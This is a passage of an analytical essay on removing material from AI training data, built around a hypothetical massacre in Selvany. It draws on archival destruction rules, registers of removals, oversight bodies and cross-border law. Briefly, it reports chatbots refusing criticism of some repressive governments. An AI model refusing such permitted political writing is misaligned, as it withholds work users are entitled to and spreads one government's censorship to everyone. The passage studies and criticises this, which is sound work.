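The nearest equivalent is for someone other than the developer to keep a copy of the removed documents, along with the reasons for removing them. If an appeal succeeds, the developer can train the next model on those documents. For many documents this would take little work, because an archive or newspaper already has the original and the developer only needs to record where it is. A copy matters most for pages that have since disappeared from the web.

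A copy of the old model is a poor substitute and can be dangerous. If the developer kept it open to the public, someone could use the kind of attack that *CRFU* (2025) describes to compare it with the new version, and might find out what the woman from Selvany had said. An inspector could use the old version under supervision, but the developer shouldn't keep selling it.

Developers also have a technical reason to keep the rest of their training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies deletion by a program that receives only the trained model and the items to forget. For example, a toy model that stores only the largest number in its data would store 9 for both {3, 9} and {8, 9}. If somebody has the 9 deleted, retraining would give 3 for the first set and 8 for the second, but the program can't tell from the stored 9 which is right.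 The paper proves limits of this kind for several standard learning methods. A developer that throws away its training data to protect privacy may therefore be unable to carry out later deletions accurately.

Preserved copies are a problem when a person has a right to have the data erased. Half of the authorities in the European Data Protection Board's survey had concerns about back-ups, because many controllers had no procedure for erasing data from them. The Board accepts that altering a back-up isn't always wise, but in that case the controller should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores. A developer should do the same with stored training data, so that the woman's transcript doesn't return with the next model.

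The developer doesn't need to keep anything in her case, because the commission has the original under seal and the developer's copy comes from a leak. In the official's case, the court and the newspapers have the record. Only the ministry's order makes an outside copy essential, and that copy would have to be kept where the ministry can't reach it.

Safeguarding records may mean keeping them in another country. The archivists' news items for June 2026 mention growing efforts abroad to document the Tiananmen massacre as censorship in China increases. They also mention a German woman who had always thought her father was a Social Democrat. After Americans put the Nazi party's membership records online this March, she learned that he had joined in 1935. A drawback of foreign custody, as Rwanda's request for the tribunal archives shows, is that people may have to ask strangers for access to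 their own history.

### How archivists destroy records

Archivists have long discarded most of the records that reach them and justified it afterwards. They decide what to keep by appraisal, which means judging whether records have enough lasting value. Their professional rules put preservation first. The US National Archives' *The Archivist's Code* (1955) described a moral obligation to society to preserve valuable records, and the *Code of Ethics for Archivists* published by the Archives of Yugoslavia calls for archivists to appraise records impartially.

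American federal agencies create billions of records a year, so nobody can hold a hearing on each one. Instead, an agency proposes a schedule, a rule stating how long it will keep a certain type of record and what happens afterwards. No agency may destroy records without approval from the Archivist of the United States. NARA's *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2026), a notice from the National Archives and Records Administration, sets out the procedure:

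1. NARA announces the proposed schedule and posts it online with a memorandum on the records' value.
2. Anyone can comment for 45 days.
3. NARA considers the comments, consults the agency if necessary and may change the schedule.
4. The Archivist decides, taking into account the records' historical value and the rights of people whom the government's actions directly affected.
5. NARA publishes a reply to the comments and adds the schedule to a public collection that goes back to 1973.

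The April 2026 notice covered seven schedules, including one for the federal prisons' records of dispensing medication. A former prisoner who believed those records proved neglect could object before anyone destroyed them. Another schedule came from NARA itself, which has to follow the same procedure.

This fits AI training better than anything in the three fields, because it applies to rules rather than single documents. A developer could publish a schedule for its violence filter, with the threshold, a description of the sources that lose the most text, and a sample of rejected passages. Historians would have 45 days to point out that the filter drops survivors' testimony. The main weakness is that few people read such notices. The survivors' grandchildren wouldn't check a developer's website every month, so archives and victims' groups would have to do it for them.

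England, Wales and Northern Ireland have a comparable system for public bodies. Under the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021), an authority must be able to explain why it no longer holds something by pointing to a record of the destruction or to its policy. Only authorised people may decide to destroy records, and destruction policies have to allow for exceptions such as a public inquiry or a lawsuit. If a contractor destroys the records, the authority should get proof. The government issued the code under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which also allows charges against authorities that destroy records to prevent disclosure.

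The code treats closing a record differently from destroying it. When a government department sends files to the archives but wants to keep them closed to the public, it has to identify them clearly, name the legal exemption, explain why they should stay closed, and give a date for release or review. An advisory council chaired by a senior judge can question the reasons and, in exceptional cases, ask to see the file. An output filter is a kind of closure, so the same four requirements could apply to a developer who uses one. Retraining a model without a document is closer to destruction and should need stronger reasons.

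The British system is weaker when a minister is determined to keep records closed. The minister has the final word, although the council notes in its annual report when a minister keeps records closed without taking its advice. The Information Commissioner can recommend better practice but can't enforce the recommendation.

Professional ethics can't stop a determined minister either. The *Code of Ethics* of the Archives and Records Association (ARA), which covers the UK and Ireland, allows archivists to resist pressure to act against their principles. But if someone with proper authority overrules them, they haven't broken the code as long as they can document what they recommended. An archivist whom the ministry ordered to destroy the Selvany file could therefore obey and still comply with it. Later historians would at least know who gave the order, but they usually couldn't find that out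 for deletions from a training set.

The *Code of Ethics* of Queen's University Archives in Canada asks archivists who give up records to make every effort to contact the donors, and to offer the records to other archives rather than destroy them. A developer that no longer wanted a collection of testimony could likewise offer its copy to an archive before deleting it.

### Would a public register expose what it protects?

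A register of removals would be a public list of what a developer had removed, when, at whose request and why. One objection is that such a list would show curious people where to look, and there is good evidence for this from search engines.

Google used to send removal requests to the Lumen Project, a public database, including the person's identity, email address and reasons, and the address of the page. In 2022 Spain's data protection authority fined the company €10 million for two serious infringements (AEPD, 2022). The authority concluded that sharing this information defeated the purpose of asking for erasure. It was right, because anyone could have searched the database for the pages people wanted removed.

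Even notifying a publisher can backfire. In 2014 Google told The New York Times that it had suppressed links to some of its articles, including one from 2002 about a court ruling against websites that had sold worthless web addresses. The newspaper wrote about the suppression and again named two men from the 2002 article. Fortune (2014) found that a search for either name then produced the new story instead of the old one.

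Keeping no register doesn't guarantee secrecy, though. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* analysed 283 delisted pages from British news sites and used what they had in common to look for others. The method uncovered two delisted pages that nobody had reported, along with the names of the people who had requested the delistings. Unlearning can leave similar clues. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that an attacker who examines only the altered model can work out which category of data it was made to forget. Those models had forgotten an entire category, so the result is weak evidence about removing one name from a chatbot. Without a register, ordinary users don't learn about removals, but determined people may still find some of them.

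Leaving names out of the register would remove much of the objection. Great Yarmouth Borough Council, a local authority in England, keeps records of destruction that list the type of record, the date range and the authorisation, but ordinarily contain no personal data. Google has published daily statistics on delisting since October 2014, with anonymised examples. These totals are too general for a historian, but they show that a company can publish some information about millions of requests without naming the people who made them.

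Leaving out names isn't always enough. An entry that read "testimony of one woman, Selvany, removed in March" would identify her to half the town. The amount of detail should therefore depend on who asked and what they wanted removed:

- For the woman, the public register should only add one to a yearly total of confidential testimonies.
- For the official, it could state that the developer limited answers about a spent conviction for a grave crime, without giving the place.
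- For the ministry, it should give everything, including the text of the order, the official who signed it and the subject. A ministry has no private life to protect.

A fuller, sealed version of each entry would go to whoever hears appeals. That person could then notice if forty former members of one regiment had all asked for removal, even though the public saw only forty anonymous requests. A thief who obtained the sealed entries would have a list of the most sensitive removals, so the entries should refer to documents instead of containing them, and the people who run the sealed record should delete entries that no longer serve a purpose.

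### Telling users that something is missing

Few users will look at a register, but a marker in the conversation could show them that the chatbot has withheld something. In 2014, Google indicated that it might mark searches from which it had delisted pages, as it already did when it removed links to pirated material. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice*, European regulators objected because a marker would reveal that a particular person wanted something hidden.

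Google instead put a notice under searches for most names, whether or not it had removed anything, as Google's *How are you implementing the recent Court of Justice* explains. This protects people who made a request, since most other names get the same notice. But Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They’ve Made A* points out that users can no longer tell from the notice when results are incomplete. Most people will also stop reading the notice after seeing it under fifty names.

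For questions about private people, a chatbot could still use a blanket notice like Google's. It would do little for the public, but a precise marker would harm the person too much. Questions about events should get a precise marker. If the developer carried out the ministry's order, a student who asked about Selvany should read that the developer had removed material on the subject at the ministry's demand, with a link to the order.

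Whether a developer can show such a marker depends on how it removed the material. An output filter detects the question or answer it blocks, so it can display a message at the same time. ChatGPT's error message for "David Mayer" was a crude marker that gave no reason. A model retrained without the Selvany records can't detect that they are missing, so the developer would have to keep a list of removed subjects and check each question against it. That is feasible for a few government orders but not for millions of pages that an automatic filter discarded. For those pages, the published schedule is the only warning users can realistically get.

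A government that can order a removal can also forbid the marker. Chatbots there would then not mention the order, and citizens would have to learn about it from a register that the developer or someone else keeps abroad.

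## Who should hold the power to decide?

A register kept abroad can record the interior ministry's order, but someone still has to decide whether a developer should obey it. Those who could decide differ in what they know, how fast they can act and whom they answer to.

### Developers, parliaments and courts

Developers have practical advantages, whether or not they count as editors. Only their staff can see the training data, and they can switch on a filter within hours if a chatbot starts naming a witness who is in danger. Some also publish their rules. OpenAI has released successive versions of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, so a historian can compare them. But the Model Spec covers how models should answer, so she can't learn from it which pages never entered the training data.

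The main objection is that a company can change its rules suddenly for reasons nobody can check. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, Zuckerberg said the old enforcement had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta gave no examples or error rates. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer really decides alone. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on AI companies, and that officials declined every request. The public therefore can't rule out such pressure, though the refusals don't prove that any government applied it.

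An elected parliament can give people rights that no company would offer voluntarily. In December 1991 the German parliament passed a law opening the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. People the Stasi had spied on can read their own files and learn who informed on them, while archivists black out private details about other victims. The law also promised victims that they could later have their data anonymised or deleted. Parliament kept postponing that right and repealed it in 2002, before it took effect. Legislatures are slow, and in this case the delay preserved records that parliament later decided to keep.

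Memory laws are the obvious argument against giving parliaments more power over the past, because a majority can write its own version of history. A parliament also can't rule on individual documents. It is better suited to setting general conditions for removal for others to apply.

Courts and regulators can apply such conditions after hearing both sides, as they already do with erasure requests. But a court must wait for a complaint, and a regulator can have political views of its own. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the premise speculative. The secrecy is important because a regulator can punish a company for hiding its policy on Selvany without deciding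 what happened there. To punish the distortion itself, the regulator has to decide which account is correct, and the president appoints the FTC's commissioners.

### The communities whose past it is

A developer, a parliament or a court could decide about Selvany without including anyone from the town. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, focus on the people a record is about. They complement older principles for making scientific data easy to find and reuse, which don't address whose data they are. Under CARE, an Indigenous people should have authority over data about its members, lands and culture, even when a university or company holds the data.

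Several communities have put this into practice. Warumungu people in central Australia helped design Mukurtu, archive software that shows users only what custom allows them to see. The community can restrict an item to women, for example, or to one family. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days and built its own speech recognition software. It licenses its data on condition that Māori benefit.

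Mukurtu's graded access would be hard to reproduce in a public chatbot, which usually can't tell whether a user belongs to the right family. A community's authority over a model would mostly amount to a veto over training data. The community has a strong claim to that veto when it supplied the material and attached conditions to it.

Deciding who speaks for the community is difficult. Some families in Selvany may have helped the soldiers, and their relatives may now sit on the town council. Survivors can disagree with one another, and leaders can change their minds, as the Canadian chiefs now reconsidering the destruction of compensation files have done. CARE also responds to a specific history of outsiders taking Indigenous peoples' knowledge, so it doesn't automatically apply to every town with a painful past. A reasonable limit would let communities withhold what they gave, such as testimony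 or songs, but not what others wrote about crimes committed among them. Survivors in Selvany could then keep their recordings out of a model, but the council couldn't remove the court file.

### Asking the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers favoured statements with support in both. Anthropic then trained a small model on the resulting rules and compared it with one trained on rules the company had written.

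The two sets of rules overlapped by about half, and the public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories. The experiment showed that a company can turn public input into a working model without obvious damage. OpenAI ran a survey of similar size in 2025, with participants from several countries, and changed parts of its Model Spec where participants disagreed with it. In both cases the company decided whether and how to use the public's input.

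Neither experiment included a question about a massacre, and voting on short statements is a poor way to judge such an event. Requiring support from both groups protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also gives each group a veto. A group made up mainly of people who revered the army would block any rule that protected testimony against soldiers.

A panel with time to hear evidence would do better. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members of the public and a judge as chair, spent five weekends on abortion and recommended a liberal law. In 2018, 66 percent of voters approved the constitutional change that made such a law possible. This suggests that ordinary people can deal with a bitter moral question if they have time. A similar panel could decide whether models should learn from graphic accounts of rape, or how long a spent conviction should stay available. It shouldn't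 decide whether the killings in Selvany took place, and it couldn't meet for every request.

### What has Meta's Oversight Board achieved?

The Oversight Board's 20 members rule on selected posts. Meta must obey those rulings. It must also respond to the Board's broader recommendations, but it can reject them.

In an early case from 2021, the board examined Instagram's removal of a post about the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the armed Kurdish group PKK. While preparing its answers to the board, the company discovered that three years earlier it had lost an internal rule allowing such posts. Users didn't know about the rule, so they could not have complained that moderators were ignoring it. Developers' training filters may well contain similar mistakes.

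The Board's wider record is harder to judge because Meta supplies most of the figures. Turner (2026) states in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix by Meta covers 89 of them: 21 completed, 49 in progress, 17 classed as long-term, and two with no further updates planned. A response can be a refusal, so the total of 326 is weak evidence of the Board's influence. In a change directly relevant to removals, Meta followed the Board's advice and improved its notices to users whose posts it restricts after a government reports them. Turner reports that nearly all users whose posts Meta restricts under local law now receive a notice.

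The Board has much less power over large decisions. It could not stop Meta from ending its US fact-checking programme in January 2025. Dawn (2025) reports that three months later the Board called the decision hasty and recommended that Meta study the programme's replacement. Meta also funds the Board, which adds to Lazar's doubts about the Board's authority.

Bell (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the Board now wants to influence other AI companies as well. To review removals from models, it would need the power to inspect those companies' filters and order changes, and it has neither power now. It would also have to look for cases itself, because a student who never hears about Selvany, unlike someone whose post disappears, wouldn't know there was anything to appeal. Several companies could share the cost through a compulsory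 levy, so that none of them could punish the Board by withdrawing funding.

### Archivists and historians

A historian can see that the burial register matters because it confirms the survivors' dates. A judge or a randomly chosen citizen might miss this. Archivists also have professional rules for discarding records. But as Estlund argues, expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to decide for others. Both professions have also neglected whole groups of people in the past.

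The United States once gave historians and archivists real power over which government records stayed closed. In 1992 Congress passed a law that presumed the public should see records about the assassination of President Kennedy. A board of five decided which documents agencies could keep closed. The president had to consider candidates proposed by professional associations, including those of historians and archivists, and appointed three historians, an archivist and a lawyer. An agency that wanted to postpone a release needed clear and convincing evidence of harm, and only the president could overrule the board.

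By the time it closed in 1998, the board had released tens of thousands of documents. Its members had a mandate from elected politicians, a legal standard to apply and a narrow question to answer, which together answer the objection to rule by experts fairly well. But the board's job was easier than a review of AI training would be, because it dealt with one event and agencies in one country.

### Could the law make developers trustworthy?

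The law could leave the decision with developers but bind them to the interests of the people who rely on them. Shur-Ofry and Pessach proposed this in *Robotic Collective Memory* in 2020. They start with Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor who recorded answers to many questions. Students can ask questions of a lifelike image of him, and software plays the recorded answer that fits best. The students easily come to trust the image, but can't see who chose the questions or how the software picks an answer.

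A fiduciary is someone who must act loyally and carefully for a person who depends on them, as a lawyer must for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had suggested treating companies that hold personal data in this way. Shur-Ofry and Pessach extend the idea to "memory fiduciaries", meaning museums, archives and companies that use AI to convey the past. These would owe duties to people like Gutter who contribute testimony and also to everyone who uses the result:

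- They must tell users that AI is involved.
- They must explain how the system works and what material it draws on, though not publish its code.
- They must take reasonable precautions against hacking and manipulation.
- They must preserve integrity, which means not distorting the material or knowingly departing from accepted historical truths.

The duty of integrity would clearly forbid a developer from rewriting the Selvany testimony in milder words or attributing the deaths to typhus. It is less clear whether the duty forbids leaving the testimony out. Shur-Ofry and Pessach allow a broad range of editorial choices, and a developer could say that silence isn't a distortion. The survivors' grandchildren could answer that a chatbot that describes the regiment's campaign at length and omits only the killings gives a false picture. The word "knowingly" leaves another gap, because a developer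 that never checks its violence filter may never know what the filter has removed.

Companies also have a conflict of interest. Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, object to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often differ from those of users. Shur-Ofry and Pessach thought the conflict less acute for collective memory, because the organisations that convey it generally serve the public. A Holocaust foundation does serve the public, but most companies that sell chatbots do not. Shur-Ofry (2025), in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, acknowledges that private technology giants may not put the public interest first. Parliament could change company law to give users priority, a possibility that Khan and Pozen raise, according to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate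 Governance, 2020).

A fiduciary duty also needs someone to enforce it. Shur-Ofry and Pessach would let courts develop the duties case by case. This works when the person harmed notices, as a client does when her lawyer loses her money. For beneficiaries who can't sue for themselves, charity law in England and the United States lets the attorney general take trustees to court on the public's behalf. But an attorney general is part of the government, and might not sue over a removal that the government wanted. Archives and victims' associations should therefore be able to sue as well. Trustees must normally account for what they have done with the property in their care, and a similar duty for developers would give these groups the evidence they need.

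### Would many models be safer than one?

Shur-Ofry also suggests spreading power over collective memory across many competing models. Users of different models would see somewhat different accounts of the past and could compare them to catch errors, so no developer would have to be especially trustworthy.

*Growing a Tail* (Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models between July 2023 and February 2024 by asking each one ten times to list three influential people from the nineteenth century. Each model could have named 30 different people, but on average it named four or five, usually including Darwin, Marx and Lincoln. Ten people who answered the same question on X named 25 between them.

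Pooling the answers of several models hardly helped by itself. Six models together named only ten different people in 180 answers, and the other two named eight in 60. The researchers then told the six models to answer "from diverse perspectives" and raised their temperature, which makes their word choice more random. With both changes, the six models together named 33 or 37 people, depending on where the instruction appeared in the prompt.

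Those totals overstate the variety, because a few names still dominated. The researchers also measured entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that named person i. H is higher when the answers name more people and are spread more evenly among them, and 2^H is the number of equally common names that would produce the same value. For the six models, H rose from 3.0 to at most 4.2, or from about 8 equally common names to about 18. The ten people on X scored 4.6, or about 24 names.

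Shur-Ofry's claim that pooling widens the range therefore holds mainly when users also ask for variety. The models are old, the sample of people was tiny, and the low starting temperature probably made the six models look more repetitive than ordinary chatbots. The kind of variety is a more serious problem. The names that pooling added included Florence Nightingale, Friedrich Nietzsche and Albert Einstein, who was 21 when the century ended. Even when asked for variety, the two ordinary chatbots named people from outside the West only 2 to 3 percent of the time, so nobody would learn about Selvany this way.

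Different models can also lack the same information for the same reason. Suppose each of ten developers has an even chance of dropping the Selvany testimony. The chance that all ten drop it is about one in a thousand if they decide independently, but one in two if they all use the same filtered copy of the web. Political caution can also spread across the industry, as the Oversight Board's study suggests. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand.

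Competition policy should therefore cover where models get their data as well as how many companies sell them. Shur-Ofry cautiously supports public models, which countries such as Japan, Germany, France and South Korea have helped to build or fund. A public model could usefully add to a varied market by including local archives that no company has a commercial reason to collect. But it would also let the government decide what goes into the training data, so it would be dangerous for public models to replace that market.

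### One model, many countries

Most of these candidates have authority in no more than one country, whereas people in nearly every country may use the same model. Search engine companies faced this problem first. In 2015 France's CNIL ordered Google to apply delistings to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google agreed to change only its European versions, though it later offered to block the results for anyone who appeared to be searching from the home country of the person who had requested the delisting. The CNIL fined it €100,000.

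In *Google v. CNIL*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) largely sided with Google, ruling that EU law required it to delist links across the EU but not worldwide. Google also had to at least seriously discourage people in the EU from getting around the delisting. The court accepted that a link visible in New York can harm somebody in Paris, and that EU legislators could have required worldwide delisting. But many countries don't recognise a right to delisting, or weigh privacy against public information differently, and nothing in the law suggested that legislators had meant to decide for them.

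Under the judgment, the outcome of a delisting request need not be the same in every EU country, because the public's interest in a page can differ between them. EU law neither requires nor forbids worldwide delisting, so a national authority or court may still order it after weighing the rights involved. Canada's Supreme Court had already upheld a similar worldwide order in 2017, which required Google to remove a company's websites from its results in a dispute over stolen trade secrets. A Californian court then blocked enforcement of that order in the United States.

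A developer can apply *Google v. CNIL* to a chatbot only by using a filter. The filter can block an answer for users in France and allow it in Canada, although anyone with a VPN, which disguises a user's location, may get around the block. Changing the training data or the weights affects everyone who uses that model. In *Machine Unlearning*, Floridi (2023) expects that the EU's highest court might one day order a company to make a chatbot unlearn something, and considers this better than a block that users can evade. It may be better for a person like Dorian, but unless the company ran a separate European model, the order would have the worldwide reach that the court declined to impose on Google. Floridi also warns that cheap unlearning might encourage developers to collect data first and remove it later.

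Open models cross borders even more easily. If a developer removes Selvany from the training data to satisfy its own government and then releases the weights, a company in Kenya that builds a school chatbot on them gets a model with the same gap. No Kenyan authority has approved the removal, and the company may not know about it. The company could train the missing history back in, but only if somebody tells it what was removed.

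Developers could respond to conflicting national rules by offering **a separate version for each country**. Filters make this cheap, and people abroad keep their access. But people in the country that ordered the removal lose theirs, and they often have the closest connection to the event. Separate models would preserve access abroad equally well, but few companies would train one for every small country.

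**Applying the strictest rule to everyone** is simpler for the company. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and early the next year Yahoo banned such items from its auctions everywhere. That was arguably a small loss, but the same policy would let the most repressive government decide what everybody can learn. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, fears that something similar is already happening, because the models tested were more than twice as likely to refuse criticism of the repressive governments in the sample. The strictest rules can also contradict each other. Cyprus makes it a crime to deny the Armenian genocide, while Turkish prosecutors have charged people who affirmed it, so a chatbot that tried to satisfy both would have to avoid the subject.

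A third approach is **a shared minimum that no state may remove**. International law already treats some destruction of the past as everybody's concern. In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for attacks on mausoleums and a mosque in Timbuktu. In *A Right to Memory*, Tirosh and Reading propose using the language of human rights to protect collective memory more generally.

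An international minimum standard would work better if it protected the records themselves instead of listing protected events. States would spend years arguing over a list, and they would probably include the Holocaust and leave out Selvany. They could instead agree that none of them may order a removal from a model that people use in other countries, that every order must be public, and that a copy of the affected records must survive outside the control of the government that issued the order. Each country could still require filters at home, within the limits of human rights law.

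A shared minimum would be hard to enforce, because a government can ban a chatbot whose developer refuses its removal orders. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. The company no longer took part in the censorship, but most people in China were left with domestic search engines that did. A shared minimum would therefore help readers in other countries more than those in the country whose government wants the removal.

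### Does the reason for a removal matter?

No single body would judge every kind of removal well, because different reasons for removal call for different knowledge. Privacy requests, like that of the woman whose testimony leaked, need a quick and discreet answer from the developer, and a regulator or court that can correct that answer. Sending her request to a citizens' panel would expose her to more strangers.

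Developers need room to act first on safety. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. A model should be able to explain who did it, why the police failed to stop them and what happened to the victims, without explaining how to make sarin. Specialists in chemical weapons can identify the dangerous details, and a historian should then check that the developer hasn't also removed the history of the attack.

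Courts should decide **copyright** disputes, because these are about who owns a text. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a model can report what a newspaper wrote about Selvany without reproducing the article. Shur-Ofry points out that this isn't always enough, because people find extreme events hard to grasp from a summary and may need to read a survivor's own words. American law tends to favour uses that copy only part of a work or transform it, which could encourage developers to paraphrase testimony they ought to quote. A judge considering whether to order a training set destroyed should also ask whether the material survives elsewhere, even if neither side raises the question.

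When a government wants something removed for political reasons, neither it nor a developer that needs its permission to operate should have the final say. An independent court is the natural place to challenge the order, and archivists and the affected communities should be entitled to take part. In a country without independent courts, people would have to rely on copies and public registers abroad.

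Governments and private individuals can disguise their reasons for requesting a removal. A ministry may describe testimony about its soldiers as a security risk. Whoever requests a removal therefore shouldn't be able to choose which procedure applies. A reviewer could check the stated reason against what the removal would cover. A request that cites the safety of two families but covers the officers' names is at least partly political.

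The right procedure also depends on how easily people can find the record elsewhere. If one of twenty models omits Selvany and the others draw on different sources, that model's developer can reasonably have wide discretion. A developer that supplies the only chatbot in a country's schools, or the default assistant on most phones, should have to give reasons and accept outside review even when it omits material it could otherwise leave out freely.

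A company's worldwide market share is a bad measure of this dependence. A student who asks about Selvany in English may have twenty good models to choose from, while the survivors' grandchildren may have only one that works well in their language. The developer of that model might be a small company that no competition authority has investigated.
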